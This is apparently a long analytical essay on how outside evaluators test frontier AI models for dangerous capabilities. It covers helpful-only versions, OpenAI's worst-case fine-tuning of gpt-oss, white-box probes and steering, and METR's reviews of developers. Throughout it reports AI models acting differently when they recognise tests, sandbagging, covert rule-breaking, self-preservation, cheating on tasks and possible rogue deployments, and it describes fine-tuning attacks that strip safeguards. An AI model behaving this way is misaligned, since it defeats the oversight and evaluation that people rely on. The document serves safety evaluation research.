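o1 and GPT-4o knew about equally much, but GPT-4o complied several times as often. If 60% accuracy were the danger line (a figure Bowen and colleagues chose for illustration), o1 might be safe to offer through an API but not to release as open weights, and GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release. With 39 requests the margin of error is wide, but the gap between 50% and 15% is too large to be chance.

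This experiment also gives a little support to the view that evaluators don't need this kind of access. Bowen and colleagues estimated dangerous knowledge from outside by asking questions that didn't trigger refusals, and they call the result a lower bound. Their method works for knowledge that innocent-looking questions can test. It is much less useful for testing whether an agent can carry out a harmful task from start to finish, as in SecureBio's DNA-screening task.

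*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, calls for separate scores for a model's knowledge, its refusals and the harmfulness of its answers. A model can refuse most requests and still give usable help on the few it answers, and evaluators cannot score the harm in an answer the model never gave. Adding the three scores into a single "risk score" would mix different units.

### The further claim about fine-tuning

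Testing a helpful-only model shows what the model does when it doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Some people think this is not enough, because someone may change the model after the developer tests it, and the changed version may be the one that causes harm.

Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can train it on anything. A customer may be able to change a closed model through a fine-tuning API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a fine-tuning attack that weakened the safeguards of both the open-weight Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bowen and colleagues found that Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, while its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model with no restrictions on the training data.

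The developer may also improve the model itself. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should train special versions of each model for dangerous tasks, such as designing a novel bioweapon, to see how capable it can become. He says that only OpenAI had committed to this and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was following through. A commenter who helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled saying then that the effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

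I think "worse than useless" goes too far, since a high score without fine-tuning is still a warning. But a low score can give false reassurance, which is what worries Adler and the commenter.

Fine-tuning raises the lower bound on a model's capabilities, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't establish an upper bound either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established methods can't give high confidence about a model's worst case.

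### How fine-tuning brings out an ability

A model may have the relevant knowledge and still do badly because it stops too early, uses its tools clumsily or answers too cautiously. Training can change these behaviors. The two main training methods have different requirements.

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects requests x with good answers y and adjusts the weights to maximise

Σ log p(y | x)

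Fine-tuning a model on example answers makes it more likely to give those answers. This takes relatively little computing, but for dangerous subjects, experts or a stronger model have to supply the answers. The trained model tends to imitate whoever wrote them.

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator supplies tasks and a way to grade attempts. The model attempts the tasks, and training maximises the average grade, E[r(x, y)], where y is now the model's own answer and r is its grade. The evaluator has to know how to check a solution, but not the solution itself. This suits hacking challenges, where finding a hidden string proves success. But the model has to make a great many attempts, which takes a lot of computing, and if it never succeeds, there is nothing to reward.

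An evaluator's access limits how it can fine-tune a model. With a typical fine-tuning API, the developer offers a fixed menu of methods and may scan the data for harmful content, which can block the dataset a biosecurity evaluator needs. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past such filters, so an evaluator who obeys them may test less than an attacker would. With unrestricted training, the evaluator chooses the data, the grading and the length of training. A developer could come close to this without sharing the weights by exempting the evaluator's account from the data filter and offering reinforcement learning with the evaluator's own grader.

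### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is a detailed public example of fine-tuning a model to find out how dangerous it could become. A company can't take back weights once it publishes them, so before the 2025 release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They wanted to know whether an attacker could bring it to the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

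The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, and who could collect specialist data but could not build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own best reinforcement-learning methods.

For biology, they removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data included public biology question sets, OpenAI's internal datasets, and laboratory protocols into which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser, blocked websites that contained the solutions, and reserved professional-level challenges for the final test.

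They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology they used a helpful-only o3. They did not fine-tune the three open-weight models, and used prompts to get past their refusals instead.

The biology results depended heavily on the type of test:

| Test | Human comparison | Result |
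|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Released model about 0%, because it refused; fine-tuned model above the experts |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | Expert consensus: 80% | Fine-tuned model one point above o3; all models below the consensus |
| Finding errors in published protocols (108 questions) | Median expert: 42% | All models below the median expert |
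| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Strong expert (80th percentile): 36.4% | All models below the strong expert |

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every test except the multiple-choice one. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the untuned gpt-oss.

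The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first on the multiple-choice test. Its results aren't exactly comparable with those of Wallace and colleagues, because they tested a nearly final version rather than the release version.

Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed about 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, and letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most 4 points.

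Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far persistence would get an attacker. They fitted this formula for the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate of one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that a model that has failed once is likely to fail again. The fit suggested that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts could be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but an intruder making them on a live network would probably be noticed. The figure is an extrapolation, and the formula assumes that the model would solve every challenge with enough attempts.

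Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither change could help much on the hacking tests, because the original model never refused them and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. OpenAI had also given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before the study. The study is therefore good evidence for testing helpful-only models with good tools, but only modest evidence that specialist fine-tuning adds much more. Fine-tuning might add more for a model with less prior training, or with better data. Wallace and colleagues list the small datasets and simple scaffolds among their limitations, and say that restoring the biology documents they filtered out of the original training data might also help an attacker.

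### Why outsiders reviewed the method

OpenAI asked outsiders to review this study instead of repeating it. Even with the weights, which have been public since the release, repeating it would take the computing budget, the training software and the private datasets. SecureBio independently checked part of the result by testing the fine-tuned model with its own evaluations, but OpenAI did all the training.

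METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to METR (2025), the draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

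The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent. An earlier version of the protocol test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. It also added training data on finding protocol errors and built the new test from unpublished protocols. It declined to use the stronger best-of-several scaffold on every evaluation because it expected little gain.

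o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one, finding errors in published protocols. The judgement that a model was below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on that one skill out of the four tested. METR's most important request was for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered it only in part. It said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without that information, the reviewers couldn't check whether the measurement supported the conclusion, although they could improve the measurement itself.

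### Who has tested such versions

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, OpenAI's report on o1 stood out for comparing the model before and after safeguards. Anthropic reported only results from its low-refusal versions, Google only results with safeguards, and DeepSeek and Alibaba neither. Outside evaluators mostly tested the ordinary product. Some developers have since gone further:

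| Model | Version tested | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Helpful-only | Outside biology experts, using their own scenarios |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Helpful-only, then trained for biology or hacking | OpenAI; SecureBio for biology |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Filters off, refusals left in | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Railfree, alongside the launch version | SecureBio and METR |
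| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Helpful-only, on an influence-campaign test | Anthropic |

OpenAI also says that outside teams testing cybersecurity and biosafety have had access to models both with and without safeguards. The GPT-5.6 Sol tests are the closest 2026 counterpart to the gpt-oss study in this list, but they cover only the removal of refusals. METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include fine-tuning.

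Access to a model without safeguards doesn't solve every measurement problem. METR (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with its raw chains of thought, but still couldn't produce an estimate it trusted of how long a task the model could complete. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

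### Objections

A helpful-only model's score determines how good the safeguards need to be, so evaluators have reason to test it even though the public gets a different model. Critics can fairly say that such tests overstate the danger from customers as long as the safeguards hold. But this is a better reason to test the product as well, which Bowen and colleagues also want, than to skip the helpful-only model. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that matters depends on how useful the answers are, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

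Some users get a less restricted model. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, is for a small number of trusted partners. An outsider who tests only Fable 5 learns little about what a careless or compromised partner could do with Mythos 5.

Another objection is that removing refusals can damage a model, so that tests of the helpful-only version understate the model's ability. This happened with o1 on two of OpenAI's tests. But the helpful-only gpt-oss kept its general science score, and Bowen and colleagues found that Llama 3 models trained not to refuse kept their accuracy on chemistry questions. An evaluator can check for this damage by giving both versions a harmless test of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only version does worse, its dangerous-capability score is probably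 too low. The developer should also report how often the helpful-only version still refuses.

The objection I find most serious is that fine-tuning may exaggerate what a realistic attacker could do. Few criminals have OpenAI's training software, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Training on test-like questions can also raise a score without adding much practical skill. Researchers know whether a model had an ability before fine-tuning if they planted it themselves, but with a real model they have to guess whether it was already there.

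How much this matters depends on the result. If a model stays below the threshold after a strong attempt to push it over, as gpt-oss did, a weaker attacker would probably fail too, so exaggeration makes the finding stronger. If fine-tuning pushes the model over the threshold, the evaluator still has to ask who could do the same, at what cost, and whether the training supplied the dangerous knowledge. Giving a weaker model the same training would help answer the last question. If it improves just as much, most of the gain probably came from the training data.

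A threat scenario can also assume too weak an attacker. METR notes that OpenAI's scenario left out a biology company that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. A criminal who downloaded those weights would benefit from the retraining without needing the company's budget.

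## The case for weights and internal states

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model still judges it by what it writes. Supporters of white-box access want outsiders to be able to read and change the model's activations, gradients and weights as well. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that evaluators who can only query a model miss too much. A newer argument is that if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its answers in the test don't show what it would do elsewhere.

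Both arguments are for access to the model's internals, which a developer could grant on its own servers. The arguments for giving evaluators a copy of the weights are different and weaker.

### The 2024 argument, premise by premise

Casper and colleagues start from the objection that nobody can try every input, so black-box tests tend to miss backdoors and unusual jailbreaks. This objection applies directly to a claim that a model cannot help build a weapon. But an evaluator also reads activations one input at a time, so internals help with this problem only if they reveal something about untested inputs.

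An evaluator who can only send queries also can't study the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues give the example of input and output filters. This problem matters when testing for dangerous capabilities too, but a developer can solve it by switching the filters off for one account, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. It is therefore a good reason to ask for a model without safeguards, but a weak one to ask for its activations.

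Black-box results also depend on which questions the evaluator asks. In one of the paper's examples, a system passes a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. In another, which applies to any test, a developer who knows the questions changes the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. For instance, a developer could train a model to fail a published biology test without removing the knowledge being tested.

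Two more of the paper's criticisms of black-box access have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Black-box explanations of a single decision often mislead, which matters to people with a legal right to know why software rejected them. Queries also give developers few clues about how to fix a flaw. But language models' explanations of their own answers tend not to match how the models reached those answers, which is a reason for caution about chains of thought when evaluating dangerous capabilities.

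The last premise is that access to internals allows stronger searches. In image recognition, attacks that use gradients find failures far more effectively than unguided guessing. For language models, Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first found through white-box searches on an open model. This shows that gradients are valuable, but also that outsiders could get some of the benefit without access to GPT-4's internals.

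The paper's evidence about particular models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2, is out of date. Every outside audit of a leading model known to its authors as of January 2024 had been black-box. Some evaluators now get raw chains of thought and models without safeguards, which partly addresses the paper's complaint. Researchers have also since deliberately hidden abilities in models to compare methods with and without internal access, and those experiments better show how much internal access helps.

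### What the internals let an evaluator do

Gradients make searches much faster because they show how small changes to the input would shift the output. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether any 20-token string makes a model fail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one token of the string, and an evaluator with only queries has to try them one at a time. A single gradient calculation roughly ranks all of them, and the evaluator then tests the most promising. The ranking is rough because there is nothing halfway between two words. The strings these searches find often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that unusual gradient patterns can help reveal a backdoor.

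The evaluator can also try to make the model give a harmful answer by altering its activations directly instead of its input text. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that stays safe under these changes deserves more confidence than one that has only resisted hostile prompts. A harmful answer is harder to interpret, because perhaps no real input would put the model in that state.

A probe is a small calculation that reads a concept from the activations. To build one, the evaluator can record activations on two sets of prompts that differ only in the concept and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, v. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes how to apply it to a new prompt. The researcher takes the activations hₜ at one layer for each of the prompt's T tokens, computes the dot product of each with v, and averages:

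score = (1/T) Σ hₜ · v

An evaluator might use a probe to check whether a model that gets a chemistry question wrong represents the right answer internally. A high probe score suggests that the concept is present even if the model never mentions it.

Casper and colleagues hope that probes can also show that a model doesn't represent something. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's opinions. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, this would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander to those views than a set of sample conversations. For a weapon, the equivalent would be showing that the model doesn't represent the necessary knowledge. That would be very valuable, because querying can't show it. But a bad probe may also find nothing, so the evaluator first has to show that the probe can find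 knowledge the model certainly has.

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h̃ = h + λv

In steering, a positive λ strengthens the concept and a negative λ weakens it. A probe can only show that a concept accompanies a behaviour, while steering lets the evaluator change the concept's strength and see whether the behaviour changes.

With a custom training objective, the evaluator can train the model on its internal states as well as its answers. An ordinary fine-tuning API pushes the model towards good answers. An evaluator who writes the loss function could add a penalty for recognising a test, for example:

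loss = −log p(y | x) + β s(x)

Here s(x) is a probe's score for whether the model recognizes the question x as a test, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training would push the model to give the good answer y without treating the question as a test. It might also teach the model to represent that recognition in a way the probe can't read, so the evaluator would need a second method to check for this.

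### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the newer argument that some deception can't be found by running more queries of the same kind. A model that deceives its users only when it doesn't recognise a test will behave perfectly in a test it recognises, and so will a model that never deceives them. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to suppress the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

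Test results can be hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little tendency to protect itself from replacement (12.7%), but showed signs of recognising the test in 42.6% of cases. The paper concludes that without steering evidence, nobody can tell whether this was good behaviour or strategic sandbagging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

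*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Recognising the test makes the result misleading only if the model acts on that recognition.

Apollo Research is mainly concerned with loss of control, and so with what a model chooses to do. For claims about what a model *can* do, the concern is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, so the argument for access to weights and internal states is strongest when the model might have a reason to underperform. GPT-5.5 recognised many of Apollo's tests and still answered correctly. The argument applies more directly to tests of safeguards, because a model might refuse a dangerous request in a test and comply with it in real use.

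### How often models recognise tests

Evaluators need only query access to measure how well a model recognises tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts from a set of 746 came from evaluations or real use. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each closed model family, the newest model scored highest. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

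These scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08, and that all the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. They also measured what a model can tell when asked, which may differ from what it thinks about unprompted.

Researchers first looked for unprompted test recognition in models' reasoning text. Li and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it 20% of the time early in training and 80% later. Rates were much lower in other settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare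 in its tests of whether models exploit loopholes, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

Internal states can reveal much that a model's text leaves out. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the tool found that the model recognised it was being tested in 7.6% of its turns, with ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, it found seven cases, or 0.3%. Apollo Research gives the rates as 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken, so an outside evaluator who could read the full chain of thought but not the activations would have missed most of this recognition.

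Later figures are higher, but they aren't comparable with the 7.6% because they count whole transcripts, each containing many turns. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying in which direction, or how far, the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, which readers need to know to correct the test results.

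### What happened when researchers changed the recognition

Researchers can make a model more or less likely to recognise that it is being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering cut the share of tests in one dataset that the open model QwQ recognised from 17.7% to 0.81%, or raised it to 57.9%. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on its o3 model, editing the model's written reasoning and counting covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. The self-preservation study steered the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two Claude models in the prompt that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

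| Model | Change | Result | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Removed test-aware reasoning | Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% | Editing the reasoning |
| o3 | Inserted test-aware reasoning | Covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6% | Editing the reasoning |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Suppressed awareness | Self-preservation nearly unchanged | Activations |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Strengthened awareness | Self-preservation fell from 56.7% to 39.9% | Activations |
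| Claude Fable 5.1 | Added a line about the benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% | Queries |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Added a line about the benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% | Queries |

In every row except one, the model behaved better when it had more reason to think it was in a test. The exception is the attempt to suppress test awareness in Nemotron, which barely changed its behaviour. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of Nemotron's answers before the attempt, so there was little to suppress, which makes the result less reassuring. The Fable result comes from a single task in a post that is, by its own description, very tentative.

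The o3 result, the strongest in Apollo's paper, required researchers to see and edit the model's raw chain of thought but not its activations. A developer could allow that access through an API. Activations become necessary when the model doesn't write down what it has recognized.

Anthropic's experiment on Mythos Preview addresses that harder case. Anthropic built three directions, for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and faking good behaviour under observation, and suppressed each one. It kept the strength at 0.1, roughly the highest possible before the model's output began to degrade. As a control, it also steered with directions unrelated to testing, built from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

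Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it misbehave somewhat more, mostly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering. Anthropic ran this test on an early version of the model, so the final one may differ. In June 2026 Anthropic reported similar results for Claude Sonnet 5. Its internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, but its behaviour changed only modestly.

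The effect is real but modest in most of these experiments. The increase in cooperation with misuse matters most for dangerous capabilities, and it suggests that ordinary refusal tests make a model look somewhat safer than it is. Apollo Research's view that evaluators should assume awareness of being tested always materially affects black-box results goes further than this evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

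Apollo Research asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also wants "steerable endpoints", which are versions of the model that let an evaluator reduce the model's awareness that it is being tested. Its best argument for these is that a developer that relies on steering in its own system card can't easily claim the method is too immature for outsiders. Apollo sells no models but does carry out these evaluations, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

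### What only a copy adds

Remote white-box access could support every test described so far. What a copy adds is more control over the conditions of testing.

One advantage of having a copy of the weights is that an evaluator could retest a model years after the developer retired it. A second team could also use the copy to check the first team's work. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, for 10 business days. If someone invents a better scaffold or probe next year, METR can try it on that model only if Anthropic still runs it and grants access. A developer could promise to keep old versions available, but the evaluator would have to trust the promise.

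An evaluator with its own copy of the model also avoids the developer's rate limits, but must pay for the hardware. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte of memory at one byte per weight, and running hundreds of long hacking attempts on it takes further computing power. Privacy is a bigger gain, because a developer can see any secret test questions sent to its servers. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass. Government evaluators with classified questions about weapons have an even stronger reason not to send them.

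The third advantage is that evaluators can be certain which model they are running. In June 2026, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced in its system card that in a narrow set of cases it would alter users' queries and steer the model, without telling them, to avoid helping with frontier AI development. After a strong public reaction, the company switched within 48 hours to visibly handing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Under the original policy, an outsider testing whether Fable 5 could automate AI research might have measured a deliberately weakened model without knowing it.

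Evaluators with official access also rely on the developer's labels to know which model they are testing. METR (2026) based its findings about Claude Mythos 5.2 partly on API access to a snapshot that another of its reports calls "Model 3 Early". An evaluator with a copy of the weights can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and prove that every run used the same weights. To check that the public product also uses those weights, the evaluator would still have to compare the copy's answers with the product's or get proof from the developer's servers.

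Evaluators can get most of these benefits remotely, without a copy of the model, through guaranteed retention, accounts without limits, or sealed computing environments that hide the questions. A copy also gives thieves another place to steal the model from. For a closed model, the case for white-box access is therefore much stronger than the case for a copy.

### Can anyone trust the readings?

Interpretability results are easy to misread. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model gpt-oss-20b with features related to scheming and found that its test awareness rose, but features related to sycophancy raised it about as much. A researcher who had tried only the scheming features could easily have concluded that the model recognised tests because it was scheming. Steering with random directions, as Anthropic did, helps by showing the effect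 of steering itself, but it doesn't rule out every other concept as the explanation.

A probe can also be wrong. Anthropic called its test-awareness probe for Mythos Preview somewhat noisy, and the probe agreed only weakly with the tool that describes activations in English. If the 0.3% rate in real coding work consisted entirely of false alarms, and the same rate held in the audits, false alarms would account for only about 4% of the turns with signs of recognition. But Anthropic says the rate could be higher in high-stakes conversations. At 5%, false alarms would account for nearly two thirds of those turns. Although Anthropic has full access to its models, its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

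Sometimes a prompt works better than steering a model's internal states. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a special marker when it takes a prompt for a test. Adding a line saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's rate to almost zero, while steering with vectors reduced it less. This is encouraging for evaluators who can only query a model. But a more suspicious model might not believe the line, and telling this model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect.

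A model may also know facts relevant to a dangerous task without being able to perform it. A probe might show that a model represents a fact about a pathogen, but not that the model could guide someone through weeks of laboratory work. The probe result can give an evaluator reason to doubt a low score. To show that the capability exists, the evaluator still has to get the model to do the task, using steering, fine-tuning or better prompts.

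The most practical obstacle is skill. Charnock and colleagues knew of no pilot of this access on a closed model as of January 2026, so few outside teams can have practised on one. Casper and colleagues argue that this is a reason to grant access, because outsiders can't improve methods they can't try. Steerable endpoints would require less skill, since the developer would supply the direction and the evaluator would only run the tests. But a direction that suppressed awareness too weakly would make the model look better than it is, so the evaluator would need to see how the developer built and checked the direction, and be able to try its own.

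## The case for evidence from inside the developer

An evaluator with access to a model's weights could not tell from them that the developer had left a high score out of the system card. Some evaluators therefore think that access to the model is the wrong way to judge an outside check. They want to examine the evidence behind the developer's claim, including training records, internal results, transcripts, earlier versions of the model, and what the staff know.

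According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings, check that its methods are robust, and supplement its work with expertise or evidence the developer lacks. They can do much of this from logs and documents, as outsiders did when they reviewed the method of OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

The argument is strongest for claims about automated AI research. An outsider can give a model research tasks, but how much the model speeds up a company's research depends on how its staff use it, and only the company has records of that use.

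### Testing before the final version

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the last version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

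Apollo Research gives three reasons for using evidence from inside the developer. First, companies use their models internally long before release, and in that time a model could start a "rogue deployment", in which it operates outside the company's control, or sabotage the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

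Evidence from inside the developer matters more for some dangerous capabilities than for others. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen can usually reach only what the company sells, so testing the final version is mostly enough unless someone steals an earlier one. But a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, where staff may already rely on it by the time outsiders can test it.

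Apollo Research proposes that third parties carry out "training-run assessments", studying intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training, the tasks and reward signals that shaped it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises from 20% to 45% over several checkpoints and then falls to 25% in the final one, while its general programming score keeps rising. An evaluator who tests only the final version would report 25% and miss the earlier peak. Seeing the whole series would prompt the evaluator to ask whether the developer removed the ability or the model learned to refuse or underperform, and the training records should help to distinguish these explanations. Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments itself and proposes them mainly for detecting models that scheme against their developers.

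### METR's reviews of developers

METR (2025) proposed to assess each AI company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. It would draw on capability tests, real-world effects, and information it requested from the companies.

A simple form of evidence from inside the developer is its answers to a list of questions. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A checklist is useful and takes little effort, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word for the answers.

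Anthropic has given METR more access. It publishes risk reports arguing that its models pose little danger, and METR reviews those arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. For its March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) was shown five passages left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

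METR disagreed most sharply with a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also objected that the argument overlooked how AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

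METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An evaluator who only queried Opus 4.6 would never have found the miscounted response, but METR also needed test results to decide whether the conclusion was right. Anthropic then prepared a revised public version, and METR published a second review of the changes. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private.

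The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over four weeks in February and March, METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) divides the question into whether the agents have the motive, the means and the opportunity. Tests of a model can give evidence about motive and means, but opportunity depends on the permissions that staff give the agents and on what the monitors miss, so METR needed the companies' help to judge it. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

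A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to test them. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The exercises tested safeguards rather than capabilities, but a developer relies on those safeguards when it calls a capable model safe to use internally.

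### How fast AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Several developers track automated AI research as a dangerous capability because models that help build better models could make progress too fast for anyone to control. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in a public risk report in August 2026 that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

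METR then spent eleven weeks, ending in late October, checking the claim from inside the company, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

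| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
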